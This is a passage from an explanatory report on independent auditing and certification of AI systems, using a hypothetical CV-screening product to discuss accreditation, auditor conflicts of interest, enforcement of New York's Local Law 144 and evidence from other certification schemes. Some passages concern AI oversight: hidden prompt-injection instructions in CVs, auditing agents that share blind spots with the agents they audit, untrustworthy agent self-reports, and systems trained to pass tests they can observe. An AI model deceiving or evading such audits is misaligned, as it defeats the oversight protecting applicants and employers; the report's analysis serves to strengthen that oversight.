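Subcontracting also lets the certifier replace a weak laboratory without changing the scheme. But laboratories that depend on one certifier for most of their income may be reluctant to report results that upset the certifier's customers. The certifier could reduce this pressure by assigning laboratories itself, rather than letting vendors choose, and by paying the same fee whatever the laboratories find.

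### A consortium

In a consortium, several organisations own the scheme jointly. For the CV-screening system, a university could prepare the test CVs and keep them secret, a security firm could maintain the collection of attacks, and a certification body could decide whether to certify. Employers and groups that represent applicants could help set the pass marks.

Sharing the test material would save a lot of money. Suppose each of the 48,000 CVs costs $10 to write and check, or $480,000 in total. A certifier with one customer would have to recover all of that from a single vendor. If 12 vendors joined the scheme, each would pay $40,000, though the university would have to replace any CVs that a vendor managed to see. Employers could also compare the 12 products directly, because all of them would have taken the same test.

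Joint ownership makes urgent decisions harder. If a hidden instruction that works on the CV-screening system spreads among applicants, someone must be able to suspend the certificate without calling a meeting of five organisations. ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a certification body to be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, that can be held responsible for its certificates. The consortium would therefore have to set up a company or give one member the final decision. The AICPA and AIUC's offering will be an early test of how well two organisations with different methods and interests can share certification work.

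A consortium makes little sense for one vendor with one product, so the vendor of the CV-screening system would do better now with an accredited certification body that hires separate laboratories for bias and security. This lets the scheme use specialists whom no single firm employs. If several of the vendor's competitors join, the scheme's owner could hand the test CVs and attacks to a consortium and leave certification decisions with the certification body.

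## Making sure the assessor is competent and independent

An employer can't repeat the tests behind the CV-screening system's certificate, so it has to rely on whoever ran them. Those people need the skill to find a problem, and they must be willing to report it even though the vendor pays them.

### How an accreditation body assesses an assessor

A national accreditation body such as UKAS begins by reviewing the applicant's procedures, contracts and staff records. Its assessors then visit the office, read files from finished jobs and watch the applicant's auditors at work with a client. If the results are good enough, the body accredits the applicant for a list of named activities and rechecks it at intervals.

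Laboratories can also take part in proficiency tests, in which several of them measure the same thing and compare results. Suppose three laboratories receive release 4.2 of the CV-screening system and the same 8,000 CVs. Two report an impact ratio of 0.87 for women, and the third reports 0.94. The third laboratory had discarded every CV that the text extractor couldn't read, and more of those came from women. An assessor who looked only at its procedures and staff records would probably have missed this.

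ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). The general standard requires a certification body to set competence criteria for the people who review applications, carry out audits and make decisions, and to show that its staff meet them. It also forbids the body to sell advice on management systems. If a related firm has advised the client, the usual safeguard is to wait two years before certifying. But the same rules apply to certifying environmental management systems, so an auditor could meet them without knowing what training data are.

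ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. ISO explains that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. For the vendor of the CV-screening system, the audit team would need someone who could notice that the risk analysis left out hidden instructions in CVs, and someone who could tell whether the vendor's bias data resembled real applicants. One person doesn't have to know all of this, because the general standard's competence requirements apply to the team as a whole.

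ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't cover laboratories because management system auditors do a different job. They ask to see the vendor's latest bias test, check that a suitable person ran it and find out what the vendor did about the result. Laboratories have to measure impact ratios and write prompt injections themselves, so ISO/IEC 17025 requires them to show that their methods work and to estimate the uncertainty of their results. ISO says that schemes for certifying AI products under ISO/IEC 17065 can also incorporate ISO/IEC 42006. The owner of the scheme for the CV-screening system could use it for the part of the assessment that examines the vendor's processes, but would still need separate rules for the laboratories.

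### Accreditation and a scheme owner's approval

Several kinds of organisation approve assessors, and many of them call the result "accreditation".

| Who gives the approval | What they check | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body, such as UKAS | Competence and impartiality against an international standard, for named activities | Accreditation bodies from other countries |
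| Scheme owner, such as AIUC | Whether an auditor can apply the owner's own standard | Often no outside body |
| Industry body, such as CREST | Methods, policies and staff against the industry body's criteria | Depends on its own rules |
| Accountancy regulators and professional bodies | Licences, conduct and samples of finished work | Mostly the state and the profession itself |

A scheme owner's approval can be worth having because the owner knows its standard better than anyone else and can add a requirement as soon as a new attack appears, while an international standard takes years to change. But an owner that earns more when auditors issue more certificates has a reason to approve auditors too readily and to keep the lenient ones. National accreditation bodies also charge fees, but each EU country has only one, and it may not operate for profit. These bodies also may not compete with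 each other, so a certifier that fails with one can't simply apply to a more lenient one in another country.

An employer that sees "accredited" on a report should ask who gave the accreditation, against which standard and for which activity.

### Where the conflict of interest comes from

The vendor usually chooses and pays the assessor, decides what it will examine, and may also buy advice from the same firm. An assessor that fails the vendor's system may lose next year's fee. Applicants whom the system wrongly rejects don't pay the assessor, so they can't put the same financial pressure on it.

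Paying an assessor the same fee whatever the result only partly protects its independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, points out that an auditor may still think future work depends on favourable findings. Letting the vendor choose the assessor makes this worse. The vendor could ask five laboratories for a short private trial and hire the one that found least, and an employer would never hear about the other four. A firm that tests a filter for hidden text that it designed itself also has a conflict of interest, because every attack that gets through is evidence of its own mistake.

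Two failures outside AI show how certificates and reports can lose their value without anyone taking a bribe.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone, which it had no approval to use.

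TÜV Rheinland had never ordered an inspection of the implants or examined the manufacturer's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the implants contained the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts reached conflicting decisions on TÜV Rheinland's liability.

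The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires surprise audits at least once every five years, along with tests on samples. This addresses the main weakness, which was that a manufacturer willing to deceive its auditor knew when to prepare and what the auditor wouldn't look at.

The vendor of the CV-screening system could do something similar by getting a certificate for a system that uses an expensive language model, then switching to a cheaper one between visits. The vendor writes its own approval records, so they could look perfect, but the model supplier's invoices would show which model the vendor was paying for. An auditor should therefore ask for the invoices without notice, and the certification contract has to allow this.

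### Hasty SOC 2 reports

The second failure is closer to AI because it concerns SOC 2 reports, which cover software vendors' controls. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy, describes dozens of companies that sell software for preparing for these examinations. Some promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Most are not accountancy firms and can't sign a report, so they refer clients to firms that can. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

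Accountants worry about the volume because it can leave little time for each report. If a firm with ten examiners signs 1,000 reports a year and each examiner works 220 days, each report gets an average of 2.2 working days, often for evidence that covers several months. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman and a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with such firms, but the AICPA has acted on the same concern.

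In these cases the accountant may depend more on the software company than on the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, the AICPA's ethics guidance from April, lists contract terms that can threaten independence or breach the profession's standards. A software company might supply most of an accountant's clients, set the deadline or fee for the examination, or charge the accountant for access to evidence. It might also forbid the accountant from disparaging the company, which could stop the accountant from telling a client about a fault. The guidance says that advertisements promising a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules, and that accountants are responsible for what others promise on their behalf.

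Peer reviewers, who inspect samples of other accountancy firms' finished engagements, have also changed how they look for bad work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that checking one file is often not enough, because a copied report can look reasonable on its own. When the risk seems high, reviewers may now select about five engagements from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm ignored each client's risks, the work doesn't meet professional standards. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early on, starting in June 2026.

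This method would work well for AI certification. The owner of the scheme for the CV-screening system could compare the attacks in five reports from one laboratory. If the laboratory had tried the same 600 hidden instructions on every vendor's product, even though one reads scanned CVs and another conducts chats, the owner would have good reason to suspend the laboratory.

### Remedies for the conflict

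Brundage and colleagues borrow many of their remedies from financial auditing. The table applies the main ones to the CV-screening system.

| Source of the conflict | Remedy they propose | A possible rule for the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays | No payment that depends on the result, and no heavy reliance on one client | The vendor pays the scheme's owner before testing, and the owner pays the laboratory |
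| The company picks the auditor | Standard terms, and disclosure of financial ties | The owner assigns a laboratory from a public list |
| The company sets the scope | Auditors choose their methods and can widen the inquiry | The laboratory may spend a tenth of its time on anything it finds suspicious |
| The firm also sells advice | Strict separation of audits from consultancy | No firm tests a product it has advised on in the past two years |
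| Staff change sides | Cooling-off periods in both directions | A tester who leaves the vendor waits a year before testing its products |

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A bias laboratory that earned $2 million a year and charged one vendor $400,000 would exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a low limit would work for auditors of the most advanced developers, because they have so few potential clients. Many more vendors sell hiring software, so a scheme for it could set a stricter limit.

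They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. For example, if the vendor refused to release its logs for March, the laboratory would record March as a failure rather than as missing data. In financial auditing, requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally has improved results.

Disclosure alone is a weak remedy, because an employer that learns the vendor pays the laboratory still cannot tell whether this conflict of interest changed the impact ratio. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a non-profit oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the American board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee auditors of listed companies. The body could inspect auditors, have another firm repeat an audit and withdraw credentials.

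The most thorough remedy is to have someone other than the vendor pay for the test. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, customers in high-stakes sectors or a levy on the industry. If 3,000 employers that use CV-screening products each paid $200 a year into a fund, it would raise $600,000 a year. That would pay for five full tests if each took 24 person-weeks at $5,000 per person-week. Employers have a better reason than vendors to want accurate results, but an employer that has just spent a year installing a product may not want it to fail. Applicants have the most to lose, but they would have no say unless the fund's board included them.

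Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and didn't recommend one, but they wanted progress towards them by the end of 2026. For the scheme, paying through its owner seems the best first step, because it breaks the direct link between vendor and laboratory without a new law or levy.

### Grading independence

Laboratories increasingly use AI agents to test other agents. An auditing agent may share the blind spots of the agent it tests, which can make an audit less independent, just as money can. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

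- **Control** depends on who appoints and pays the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a separate firm that the company pays gets 2. For a 3, someone else must appoint and pay the auditor and give it enforceable rights of access.
- **Shared technology** depends on how many components the auditing system has in common with the system it examines, such as the language model, tools, filters and hosting.
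- **Evidence** depends on who could have altered the records. An agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs under the provider's control get 1. Records that reveal any later change get 2. For a 3, the evidence must also rule out fabrication at the moment of recording.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, shared technology and evidence. Suppose the vendor pays an independent laboratory to audit the agent version of the CV-screening system. The laboratory uses a testing agent built on the same language model and relies on the vendor's logs. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for shared technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. If people repeat the decisive checks by hand, the shared technology grade rises to 3 and the overall grade to 1. Having someone else pay for the audit would not raise the overall grade further, because the vendor could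 still alter the logs, which keeps the evidence grade at 1.

A formula shows why shared technology matters so much. If the system and its auditor each miss a share p of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If p is 20% and the correlation is zero, 4% of faults escape both. At a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. At a correlation of 1, it is 20%, so the auditor adds nothing. Adding auditors of the same kind helps little, because n auditors with correlation ρ are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

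Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled a conventional internal audit of an agent, which used a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. In the model, the audit revealed only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have detected. They calculated that figure from assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses shared a cause with the first agent's, and didn't measure it in real audits. They also found that such an audit would reveal nothing in half the categories of fault, and this result doesn't depend on the two main assumed values.

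An audit can earn high grades for independence and evidence even if the auditor asks the wrong questions or the records are incomplete. If the vendor's tamper-proof log contained only English applications, it would still earn a 3 for evidence but show nothing about how the system handles French ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. They also say a conventional audit is enough for a system that only scores applications for a human to decide on, so the full protocol suits the agent version better than the basic product.

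### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Independent assessment can be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of an advanced AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. The two most demanding levels of audit, which need continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. A test of the CV-screening system would be much smaller, but a small vendor could still find it too expensive, and a rule that only large vendors can afford to follow would reduce competition.

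Companies also worry that an auditor who sees model internals or security documents could leak them. Other industries deal with this by having auditors work on the company's premises, using monitored computers, and by barring audit teams from using what they learn for anything else. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its system to pass them. Special hardware can protect both sides, but trials had covered only small systems that were not in real use.

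The lack of experts is harder to fix quickly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of the most advanced AI. Many specialists own shares in AI companies, and a long cooling-off period would exclude the people who know the systems best. The proposed compromise would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let its recent employees work on narrow technical tasks. Training academics could add more experts. But Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

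Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC, so they have an interest in a larger market. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government assessment of the most advanced models could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only roughly five leading developers. That argument doesn't extend to hiring software, which has far too many vendors for one public team.

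### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

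The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team checks that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

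In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists the dates that the companies set at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
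| 31 January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their task is also less clear than it was in September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model differs from assessing whether a company's controls work, and a company could hire a firm to do either and say it had kept its promise.

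Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work. Her article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI audits, and stricter qualifications would probably bring it business, but her description of the gap is accurate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, acknowledges the commercial side and argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals.

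The companies had a model for such rules in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had published eleven days before the signing. They wanted evaluators to have no owner among the leading AI companies, no other significant business with them and no reward that depends on the findings. They also asked for several evaluators at each company, the same access as senior employees, direct contact with the board, freedom to publish after a short and limited check for sensitive details, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Some signatories run evaluation organisations, so they too have an interest in this work.

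Anthropic has since published its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators need expertise and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access like an employee's, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. This goes further than the accord, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and decides what they can see. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the approach will produce meaningful oversight. The letter's condition on other business could also be difficult for any large consultancy to meet, since such firms often work with AI developers in several roles.

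Like the federal proposals, the accord doesn't require anyone to test for hiring bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public.

### The UK's roadmap

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted more than 524 companies that sold AI assurance in the UK and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It forecast that the market would reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of this market, and the roadmap considered three ways to raise their quality.

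Professional certification applies to individuals. A bias tester might have to pass an exam and accept a code of ethics, and could lose the qualification for misconduct. This would help an employer judge the members of a small specialist team that has no formal standing as a firm. But certification doesn't stop a laboratory from giving a qualified tester too little time, such as two days for a job that needs ten.

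Process certification applies to the method. For instance, an outside body could confirm that a laboratory's procedure for measuring impact ratios is sound, and every laboratory that used it would then produce comparable results. But methods for attacking language models go out of date quickly, and a careless team can misuse a good procedure.

Accreditation covers the whole organisation, including its staff, methods and impartiality, so it gives a buyer the most assurance. But it needs a settled standard to assess against, and most AI tests don't have one yet.

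The government chose to start with the assessors' profession. It planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information assessors need from companies, and it promised £11 million for new assurance methods. Starting there made sense for product testing, where the people are easier to assess than the methods. Accreditation to certify management systems has nevertheless moved ahead, beginning with BSI's.

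Progress on the rest is less certain. The government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so its plans depend on whether later ministers continue them. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that the UK's 2026 guidance on managing AI risks in the public sector recommends testing by people independent of the project team, but doesn't define how independent they must be. Until there is a definition for hiring software, the owner of the CV-screening scheme will have to write its own and publish it with the list of approved laboratories.

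## Evidence on whether audits and certificates work

Even a competent and independent assessor does little good if companies ignore the requirement, if the tests miss real faults, or if certified systems harm people as often as uncertified ones. Most of the evidence on AI is about whether companies comply, and it comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Evidence about harm goes back further in ordinary cybersecurity.

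### The early record on Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each site (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Most of the employers came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. The team found that 18 employers had posted bias audits and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

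This doesn't establish a compliance rate of 5%, because an employer without a published audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a finished audit. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or emailed the notice to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

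The range of possible compliance rates is very wide. If 10% of the 267 employers used tools that the law covers, 14 published audits would mean that about half complied. If 60% used such tools, the rate would be about 9%.

### How employers' discretion shapes the record

The New York law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight, and employers judge this themselves. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Its New York applicants avoid an unaudited tool, but nobody knows whether the process used instead is fairer.

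Discretion also affects which results the public sees. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Such a case can cost much more than the largest fine for one continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, so a lawyer might advise an employer to keep a bad audit private.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that, before their search began, took down a report with low ratios for two groups. They couldn't find out why.

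Suppose 40 employers commission audits and 20 of the audits show a ratio below 0.80. If 18 of those 20 employers withhold their results and the other 22 employers publish theirs, the failure rate among published audits is 9% (2 of 22), although the rate among all 40 is 50%.

A larger search had similar difficulties. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a researcher who hadn't saved the earlier version couldn't tell whether the results had improved.

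### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

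The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells audits of this kind.

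The 32 companies aren't a fair sample of New York employers. The agency took them from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had already published an audit. The 17 potential violations therefore come from employers that had at least tried to comply, and the comparison doesn't cover those that published nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two during the audit period, as Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants may also not know that software rejected them, or whether the employer counts it as a covered tool. Receiving only two complaints in two years is therefore very weak evidence that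 employers complied.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the agency lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and took an "education-first approach". The city's technology office did have experts, but the Comptroller found that the agency had not consulted them when it reviewed the 32 companies.

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Those refusals matter more than the changes it accepted, because better handling of complaints does little about employers whose applicants never complain.

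### Changes in 2026

The agency has since become much more active. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. By May the agency was authorised to employ 561 people, its highest number ever, though it employed only 409. But *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) lists settlements and lawsuits against delivery apps, restaurants, employment agencies and a car dealer, none of them under Local Law 144.

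AI became a higher priority later in the year. In October, the Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools before the agency contacted them. It also described a new research and analytics division that can support complex investigations. A bill introduced in May would create an office within the agency to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

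None of this yet shows that more employers comply. Better evidence would come from a random check of employers that have published nothing, in which the agency used its powers to find out what software they use.

### Whether audits find real faults

The Comptroller's review found at least 17 times as many problems as another public body had found at the same 32 companies. The difference shows how much a review's findings depend on the reviewer's skill and procedure. But the Comptroller called the violations "potential", and both bodies reviewed audits rather than testing the software, so neither count measures how many biased tools the original auditors missed.

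The rules leave auditors plenty of room to differ. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor largely decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

An audit can overlook bias when data are missing. Suppose the CV-screening system assesses 1,000 applicants, and 400 of them don't state their sex.

| Applicants | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio for women |
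|---|---|---|---|
| Sex stated | 90 of 300 (30%) | 81 of 300 (27%) | 0.90 |
| Sex not stated | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 150 of 500 (30%) | 117 of 500 (23.4%) | 0.78 |

The auditor sees only the first row and reports 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools in the published audits could often fall below four-fifths once missing data was taken into account. The audits therefore couldn't rule out bias, though this doesn't show that the tools were biased.

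Planting known faults would measure an auditor's accuracy directly. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their own analysis of hiring bias this way by adding artificial differences to see which it would detect. A scheme owner could test whole laboratories by giving each a copy of the CV-screening system with 20 hidden faults, such as a filter that rejects CVs written with screen-reader software. If a laboratory finds 12, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The owner should also send each laboratory a copy without the planted faults, since a laboratory that reports problems everywhere would otherwise score well.

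Comparing two laboratories' findings can also help estimate how many faults in a real product are still undiscovered. If one laboratory finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16 different faults, so about four are undiscovered. If both laboratories tend to overlook the same faults, this estimate is too low.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that an auditor's incentives matter as well as its skill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund,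 and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less. This supports paying the laboratories that test the CV-screening system through the scheme's owner, although emissions are easier to measure than bias.

Security specialists also think the methods for checking AI companies are unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what the field most needed. Protocols for auditing and verifying the security of AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance, and specifications for top-level red teaming ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from both recommendations. Even so, the ranking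 is a reason to doubt that a certifier can buy a ready-made procedure for verifying a vendor's security claims.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations that protect themselves against common internet attacks with basic measures such as firewalls, prompt updates and limits on who can use administrator accounts. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister said that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance than those without it. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%.

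Insurance claims are better evidence than most of what people cite for Cyber Essentials because they are measured outcomes. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* shows that monthly certificates rose from fewer than 500 in January 2017 to almost 3,500 in January 2023, but this measures only the scheme's popularity. CyberSmart reports that 69% of organisations surveyed felt more competitive after certification, a commercial benefit they could feel without being any safer.

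The 92% is hard to interpret because organisations choose whether to apply. By February 2024 just over 31,000 held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those that apply probably took more care over security to begin with. Suppose careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 5% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 20% of the others are, the claim rates are 1.4% and 4.2%. The certificate would appear to cut claims by two-thirds even though it had no effect.

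Differences in care alone probably don't explain a gap of 92%. Even if every certified organisation were careful and every other one careless, the careless ones would have to claim 12.5 times as often. Differences in size could add to the gap, since a sole trader with one laptop has less to attack than a company with 500 employees. Many certifiers include free insurance with the certificate. If the figures count those policies, the certified group may contain many tiny organisations that would not otherwise have bought insurance and rarely think of claiming on it.

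The scheme probably prevents some attacks, but the true reduction could be well below 92%. It is also unclear how much the certificate adds to the security controls it covers. The UK government's official overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, attributes the 92% to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", and an organisation can install controls such as a firewall without paying for certification.

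The case for basic controls applies to AI vendors' ordinary software, but less so to prompt injection, for which no equally dependable protection exists. Insurance claims would also be a poor measure of hiring bias, because rejected applicants rarely know they have a claim.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and Common Criteria

ISO/IEC 27001, the management system standard for information security, is the older standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. Some research on it compares the profits or share prices of certified and uncertified companies, but a certificate can raise sales without preventing breaches.

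Comparing breaches is better in principle, but companies that seek certification may already be more careful, as with Cyber Essentials, or may seek it because they hold valuable data that attracts attackers. Certified companies may also detect more of their breaches. If certified and uncertified companies each suffer 100 breaches, but the certified ones detect 80 and the others 40, certification appears to double the number of breaches. A study of ISO/IEC 42001 that counted company-reported incidents would have the same problem, since a vendor that monitors selection rates will find more bias than one that doesn't.

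Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of individual IT products. Critics have long complained that its evaluations cost too much, take too long and concentrate on the vendor's documents. Evaluations at the levels usual for commercial products have often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and taken a year or more, by which time the vendor may be selling a newer version.

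The best-known example is Microsoft's Windows 2000, which passed an evaluation in 2002. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. The evaluation did not cover protection against such an attack, but a buyer who saw only the certificate would not have known this. Jonathan Shapiro had already explained, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), that the requirements assumed non-hostile users and only accidental or casual attacks.

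Neither one case nor a count of known flaws can show whether evaluated products are safer on average. Vendors often seek an evaluation because government customers require one, and researchers and criminals search harder for flaws in widely used products. An evaluated product could therefore have more known flaws than an obscure rival and still be safer.

If the scope statement for the CV-screening system assumed that applicants were honest, its security certificate would be about as useful against dishonest ones as Windows 2000's certificate was against the Blaster worm. Slow evaluation would also do more damage here, because the vendor changes its product every month.

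### A study that would settle the question

In the most convincing study, researchers would choose at random which products get certified. Suppose 180 vendors of hiring software apply for a free certificate, and the researchers randomly assign 60 to each of three groups.

| Group | What happens in the first year |
|---|---|
| Product certification | Independent laboratories test the product for bias and prompt injection, and the vendor must repair failures to get a certificate |
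| Management system certification | An accredited body audits the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Comparison | The vendor waits a year and then gets its choice of certificate |

All 180 vendors wanted a certificate, so careful vendors should be spread evenly across the groups. Comparing the first two groups would also show whether testing the product achieves more than auditing the company.

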